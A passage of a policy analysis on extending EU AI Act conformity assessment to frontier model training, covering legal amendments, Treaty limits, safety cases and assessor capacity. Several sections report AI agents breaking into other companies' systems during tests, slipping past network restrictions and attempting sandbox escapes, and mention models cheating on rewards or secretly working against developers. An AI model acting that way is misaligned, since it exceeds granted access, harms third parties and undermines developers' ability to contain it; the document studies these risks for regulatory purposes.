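According to Legal 500, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so the Commission probably can't use Article 7 yet. Article 43 is in Section 5, so the Commission appears to be able to use Article 43(6) already, but a decision now would apply to no one until the requirements take effect.

The Commission can also use delegated acts to update the conformity assessment procedures in Annexes VI and VII (Article 43(5)) and the technical documentation requirements in Annex IV (Article 11(3)) in light of technical progress. It might use these powers to list training logs and intermediate versions of a model among the evidence that a provider must keep or a notified body may request. It could not use them to set a new standard for how developers train models, because the requirements for high-risk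 systems are in Articles 8 to 15, not in these annexes.

For general-purpose models, the Commission has similar powers over the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models with systemic risk and the contents of the documentation. A lower threshold would bring more models under the existing duties, but it would not turn those duties into a conformity assessment.

### What a legislator would have to amend

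Adding frontier models as such to Annex III, as a new point 9, would be the easy part. The entry could work only if Parliament and the Council also rewrote much of the surrounding law, because the articles that refer to the annex apply to systems rather than models.

| Provision | Why it would have to change |
|---|---|
| Article 3 | It defines conformity assessment, intended purpose and substantial modification for AI systems only. |
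| Article 6 | It classifies systems, and its exceptions assume a particular task. |
| Article 7 | It would need criteria for models if the Commission was to keep the new entry up to date. |
| Articles 8 to 15 | Several requirements, above all those on data, accuracy and human oversight, depend on an intended purpose. |
| Articles 16 and 17 | They give the duty of assessment and the quality management system to providers of high-risk systems. |
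| Article 25 | It would have to state which evidence a software firm could take over from the model's assessment. |
| Article 43, with Annexes VI and VII | They contain no procedure for a model without a system. |
| Articles 44 and 47 to 49 | Certificates, the declaration of conformity, the CE mark and registration all refer to high-risk systems. |
| Articles 51 to 55 | Developers would otherwise owe two overlapping sets of duties for the same model. |
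| Articles 75 and 88 to 93 | National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises models. |
| Articles 99 and 101 | The fines for the two sets of rules are separate. |

If legislators wanted outside assessment, they would also have to change the rules on notified bodies, because no field of competence covers general-purpose models. Article 2(8), which excludes development before release, could stay as it is if the assessment took place at release. To have an assessor approve a model before or during training, legislators would have to amend that exclusion and the similar one in Article 3(63).

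Legislators could add a clause stating that, for the purposes of Chapter III, a model with systemic risk counts as a high-risk AI system. This would deal with most of the definitions and cross-references at once. But an assessor applying Article 10 would still have to ask whether the training data suited an intended purpose that the model did not have. The November 2023 draft avoided this difficulty for general-purpose systems by instructing the Commission to adapt the requirements first, and a new law for models would probably need the same step.

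Adding an assessment to Article 55, which already contains the duties for frontier models, would take fewer amendments than changing Annex III. Legislators would have to define what the assessor checks, who carries out the assessment and what happens if a model fails, but they would not have to adapt rules written for recruitment tools and credit scoring to a model with no specific purpose. Frontier models would be assessed without being classified as "high-risk" under the Act.

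The Commission would have to propose either change, probably under Article 114 of the Treaty, the internal market provision that the European Parliament and Council used for the Omnibus. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, with a deadline approaching and broad agreement that the high-risk rules needed more time. The original Act took more than three years.

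## Should conformity assessment be extended to training, and would it work?

Parliament and the Council could extend conformity assessment to training by making approval of a model's training a condition of releasing the model in the EU. Or they could require a permit before a large training run begins, even if the developer never plans to release the model. A release condition would build on current law. A training permit would cover more models but face much greater legal and practical problems.

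### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 are the main argument for extension. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this the company's most severe incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that days after OpenAI revealed the attack, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during its own tests. In September, another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi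 in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

The September incident seems to have done little damage, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions. In both cases the agents were working for their own developer, not a customer, so a check tied to a product's release would not have covered what they were doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

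However, the existing assessment would probably not have prevented these incidents even if it had happened earlier. Article 15 protects a high-risk system against attackers, but in these cases the models attacked other people's computers. A notified body that had approved OpenAI's training data in June would have had little reason to inspect the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents ran. The incidents are good evidence for rules on how developers contain and monitor their models, but a conformity assessment would help only if legislators added such rules to the requirements.

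Some politicians favour liability instead. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Liability rules could let a victim claim compensation whether the harm came from a test or from a product, without requiring an inspector to understand the training run. They work best when the developer can pay for the damage. thezvi writes that some interference with other companies from OpenAI's experiments may be acceptable if OpenAI can and does pay for it, but treats potentially unlimited damage differently.

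### One check in place of many

A single assessment of the model could also save work for the companies that build on it. The Vienna software firm in the earlier example had to assess a recruitment tool without seeing how the developer had trained the model inside it. Every other firm that licenses the model has the same problem. An assessor with full access to the developer's records could answer the questions they share once for all of them.

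Suppose 300 firms each spend 20 days on questions about the model and 30 days on their own product, for a total of 15,000 days. If a single 400-day assessment of the model replaced the 20 days at every firm, the total would fall to 9,400.

Aviation works somewhat like this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies an engine type separately from the aircraft, and an aircraft maker can rely on that certificate if its design stays within the engine's published operating limits. But a general-purpose model has no specification comparable to an engine's thrust and temperature range. A shared assessment could cover the origin of the training data but not whether the data suit recruitment in Austria, so some of the 20 days would still be needed. Any mistake in the shared assessment would also affect all 300 products.

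A release condition would provide this benefit without approval before training, because the firms need the results when they build their products.

### Other production that EU law controls

EU law already requires permission for some kinds of production and research. Medicines, aircraft and genetically modified micro-organisms are useful comparisons because authorities approve something different in each case.

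Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company needs an authorisation to manufacture medicines in the EU, even if it exports all of them. It must show that it has suitable premises, equipment and quality controls, and it must employ a "qualified person" who certifies every batch. The authority normally has 90 days to decide. A separate marketing authorisation fixes what the medicine must contain, so inspectors can compare each batch with a specification. A training run has no approved specification, since its purpose is to produce a model more capable than the last one. Legislators could still license training sites and require a named person to sign off.

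An aircraft manufacturer obtains a production organisation approval by showing that it has a working quality system and a proper link with the holder of the design approval. It can then certify that the aircraft it builds match that design. This kind of approval requires an existing design, so it would suit copying a finished model better than training a new one.

The rules on test flights are more helpful. A prototype aircraft without a certificate needs a permit to fly, and the approved conditions may restrict its route and who can be on board. The permit protects people on the ground while engineers find out how the aircraft behaves. A training permit would have a similar aim, although engineers can predict an aircraft's behaviour from physics and wind-tunnel tests much better than developers can predict what a model will learn.

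Directive 2009/41/EC, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, is the closest of the three. It applies to laboratories and factories, including university laboratories, whether or not anyone intends to sell the organism. The user assesses the risk and puts the activity into one of four classes:

- Class 1 covers activities with no or negligible risk. The user notifies the authority when it first uses the premises and can then proceed.
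- Class 2 covers low risk. The user notifies the authority of the activity, and has to wait 45 days if the premises are new to work of this class.
- Classes 3 and 4 cover moderate and high risk. The user needs written consent, which the authority must give or refuse within 45 days for premises already used for such work and 90 days for others.

If the class is in doubt, the user must apply the stricter protective measures unless it convinces the authority that weaker ones are enough. The authority can later change the conditions or stop the work.

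Under this approach, the authority approves containment that is strong enough for the plausible risks, so it doesn't need to know exactly what an experiment will produce. The same approach could work for AI training. A small run could start after a notification, while a run likely to produce a model that can break into computers would need consent. But biologists can classify an experiment partly by the organisms they start with, many of which have known effects. A developer also has a known starting point when it trains an existing model further, but when it trains a new model from scratch, it has only its experience with earlier models.

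| Activity | What the authority approves | What it can compare with | Treaty power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing medicines | Premises, equipment, controls and responsible staff | The approved specification of the medicine | Internal market |
| Producing aircraft | The manufacturer's quality system | The approved design | Transport |
| Contained use of micro-organisms | The activity and its containment, for the higher classes | Protective measures set for each class | Environment |

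### Whether the Treaty allows it

The last column of the table matters because the EU can legislate only where the Treaties give it power. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

The Court of Justice limited this power in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned almost all advertising of tobacco products in its first Tobacco Advertising judgment. The Court held that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for that market, for instance by preventing likely obstacles to trade or removing appreciable distortions of competition. The ban on advertisements on parasols and ashtrays in cafés did not make trade in those products easier.

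A release condition would probably satisfy this test, because it would set one standard for models sold across the EU, and a model that met the standard could circulate freely. A training permit fits less well because it would also cover models that are never sold, so the Commission would have to explain which obstacle to trade the permit removes. Differences between national laws on training would help it do so, but according to recital 1, the Act already prevents member states from restricting the development of AI *systems* unless the Act allows it. There may therefore be few national restrictions to harmonise, although the recital doesn't mention models.

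The case law leaves the Commission some room to argue that the internal market power covers unreleased models. In 2002 the Court upheld limits on tar and nicotine in cigarettes made in the EU for export, partly because those cigarettes might re-enter the EU illegally and undermine the rules for its market. The export rule for medicines also rests on the internal market power. The Commission could argue that an unreleased model might leak, or that its developer might use it to build products for sale in the EU. This argument is plausible for a model trained in France by a company that sells AI products in the EU, but much weaker for one trained and kept in a data centre in Texas.

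Legislators could not simply reuse the legal basis of the micro-organisms directive, because a break-in at a software company has little to do with the environment. Article 352 allows the EU to act towards one of its objectives where the Treaties provide no specific power, but only if the Council agrees unanimously. A permit for models that never reach the market might therefore need the consent of all 27 governments.

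### Proportionality and the freedom to do research

Even with a sound legal basis, an EU law may not go further than necessary to achieve its aim. The Court usually gives legislators wide discretion over complex technical and political choices, and annuls a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Legislators may act before scientists fully understand a risk, but not on conjecture. The break-ins of 2026 showed that cyberattacks can happen during testing, and that risk would justify containment rules more easily than a general power to refuse training.

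OpenAI's recent safety measures give some evidence of what such rules would cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The stricter security also caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI accepted these burdens without being legally required to, so a court would be unlikely to find similar measures manifestly excessive for a company of its size.

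Waiting for permission could be a bigger burden. If an authority took 90 days to approve the large 90-day run in the earlier example, the time from application to finished model would double. The developer could apply while still preparing the data, but researchers often change their plans during that period, and each important change might need a new decision.

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Article 52 allows limits on both if they are set out in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. The micro-organisms directive shows that the EU has been willing to require consent before dangerous research begins. A permit for every AI experiment would be hard to justify, but one required only above a high compute threshold would exempt almost all academic work. Protecting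 that work is a good reason to combine any compute threshold with evidence about capabilities instead of extending the permit to small models as a precaution.

### Duplication and relocation

Developers would object that they already assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, has argued that the EU has enough tools against AI systems that escape control and that the Act covers models' whole life cycle. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, adds that the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for downstream providers to report suspected breaches by model developers.

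The first months of enforcement give this objection some support. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them. Uuk reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents in November. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter the first test of enforcement. It would be sensible to see what the Commission can achieve before adding another regime.

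But the existing duties have two gaps that an extended assessment could fill. No outsider has to approve the developer's judgment that the risk is acceptable, and because the Act excludes development before release, it is doubtful that the duties bind a developer that never releases its model. Legislators could close both gaps by amending the chapter on models, without making developers submit the same evidence twice.

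A training permit could also push training out of the EU. If it applied only to data centres in the EU, a developer could train in the United States and sell the model in Europe, and most of the burden would fall on companies that train in the EU. A release condition avoids this because it applies to every model sold in the EU. Similarly, EU rules allow imported medicines to be sold only if the foreign factory meets standards at least equivalent to the EU's.

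Whether extending conformity assessment to training would work depends on the developer wanting to sell in the EU. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU's influence comes from its market of 450 million consumers and from making its requirements the easiest way for companies to prove they are trustworthy. He recommends standard reports that regulators in other countries could reuse. Such reports could persuade a developer to accept checks on a model it plans to sell worldwide, but they offer nothing to a developer that trains a model abroad for its own research.

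### Who could judge a training run?

Only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act, and a country can't designate any until it has set up a notifying authority. *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that designation becomes official when the authority tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified the body. According to the Future of Life Institute, only 9 of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority as of 17 June 2026.

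It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must give each one an identification number and publish a list of them. Announcements by certification companies can be misleading on this point. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body to be accredited for the AI Act, by the Dutch accreditation council. Accreditation confirms technical competence and often precedes designation, but does not itself make a company a notified body. DEKRA's accreditation also covers only three kinds of biometric system, so it is not evidence that the company can assess frontier models.

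Experience with medical devices is discouraging. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports a warning from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to these bodies, cites a Commission survey in which 71 per cent of them said a certificate under the medical device rules takes more than 13 months. The press release also estimates that more than 15,000 applications are waiting at 51 bodies, roughly 300 each.

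Assessing frontier training would not create a queue like that, because few companies do it. But too few assessors would understand the work. A notified body that can test face recognition on photographs may have nobody who can tell whether a reward scheme is teaching a model to deceive its supervisors. Christoph notes that qualified evaluators are scarce and that there are still no agreed methods.

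Specialist organisations come closer to what an assessor would need. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers who did the work. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it, which amounts to 24 person-months on one kind of risk at one company.

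By comparison, the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If they did nothing else, they could run six assessments the size of Apollo's at a time. The EU would therefore need to hire many more specialists or designate organisations like these four, after making sure their income didn't depend on the companies they assess.

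### What could an assessor check before a run?

Before training begins, the developer can't list everything the finished model will be able to do. Testing is unreliable even after training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. An assessor certifying that model's behaviour before training would have had to guess.

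The assessor could instead examine what already exists, such as the sandbox, the network restrictions, the monitoring, the security of the parameters and the procedure for stopping the run. It could also test the sandbox by having the developer's strongest existing model try to escape. This matters because even rare escape attempts add up over many runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to break out of its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. If that rate held over 10,000 similar runs, the sandbox would have to withstand about 150 attempts.

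Approval could also come in stages. For the run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, an authority might approve the first 10^25, require tests, approve training up to 2 × 10^25, require more tests and then allow the rest. If each review took 45 days, as consent for a dangerous experiment can under the micro-organisms directive, the developer's computers would be idle for a total of 90 days, as long as the run itself. Staged approval would be practical only if the assessors already knew the project and could decide within days.

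Conformity assessment during training also needs something to measure at each stage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common thresholds, under which every developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, but a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify the threshold or the standard of proof, and an authority could not enforce it until someone settled both.

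### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In practice, the closest thing to an assessment of training is a company's own procedure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended them to decisions about developing a model, including its training.

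In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows the large pre-training run, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

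The safety argument would cover how the developer reviews the training tasks and grading so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating, keeps the model in a secure environment, and monitors its actions during the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. The proposal doesn't cover internal or external deployment.

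The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would decide on a training run. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new fault, such as a security hole, undermines the safety argument, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

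By November the company had put much of this into practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to outside users, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

| | OpenAI's safety cases for training | Conformity assessment under the Act |
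|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reinforcement learning of frontier models | A high-risk AI system |
| Timing | Before a run starts or continues | Before release |
| Standard | The company's own guidelines | Articles 8 to 15 |
| Decision | Senior managers, each with a veto | The provider, or a notified body for some systems |
| If the evidence is inadequate | The run does not go ahead, or pauses | The provider may not release the system |
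| Legal force | None | Binding, with fines |

Safety cases suit uncertain capabilities better than fixed lists of requirements do, because the developer has to explain why its protections are enough for this particular run. They also apply at the point where the September incident occurred. But the company chooses the standard and judges its own argument. thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff, since everyone who holds one belongs to the same level of management. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

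The proposal starts too late to serve as a complete training permit, because the developer has finished the large pre-training run before most reinforcement learning begins. The late start also makes the proposal workable, because the assessor has a model to test and can use the results to decide whether the next stage is safe.

A regulator that made safety cases compulsory would still have to decide when one was good enough. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that nobody yet knows how to write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. Researchers don't know how to formulate the main claim, how to measure confidence in it or how far test results apply to new situations. A law could sensibly require a developer to write a safety case and answer an assessor's objections, but regulators could not yet treat an approved case as proof that the training was safe.

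### When paperwork replaces verification

A developer could also produce a convincing file without doing much to reduce the risk. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this "proxy compliance" and show in a mathematical model how it can arise. A vendor chooses how open to be to outside checks and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Openness helps it meet a minimum requirement, but it also makes a fine more likely. The vendor therefore meets the minimum and stops there. Up to the point where it has removed all the harm, its effort *e* is:

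*e* = (λ*F* / *k*) × (*H* + Δ)

Here λ*F* is the scale of the penalty and *k* is the cost of prevention. *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own evidence and its customers' monitoring, and Δ is its exposure through independent audits.

In the worked example, the probability of harm without any prevention is 0.6, and λ*F* and *k* are both 1. If customers find it hard to change supplier and there are no independent audits, the vendor's effort is 0.23 and the probability of harm is still 0.37. If changing supplier becomes easier, customers monitor more closely and the probability of harm falls to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

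A training run has no customers to monitor it. With customer monitoring set to zero, the same equations give an effort of about 0.18 and a probability of harm of 0.42. Independent audits with a Δ of 0.42 would then be enough to remove that risk. These numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation depends on auditors being able to recognise a problem, which is doubtful for frontier training. But it still gives a clear reason not to extend self-assessment to training, where the developer would write the file, hold all the evidence and check its own conclusions.

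Even honest documentation describes a company's procedures better than its habits. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after overseeing the safety reports for 12 major launches, blames a culture of "perpetual sprints" and wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that the debate must go deeper than specific rules or new laws. He may be right, but inspectors with legal powers also visit nuclear plants and airports, and those visits influence how people work.

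The agreements with outside evaluators show which powers an inspector of training would need. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A voluntary arrangement probably needs such terms, because a company would otherwise not let the evaluators in. If the law required the assessment, the assessor could report its complete findings to the AI Office in confidence, which would protect the developer's trade secrets without letting the developer decide what the regulator learns.
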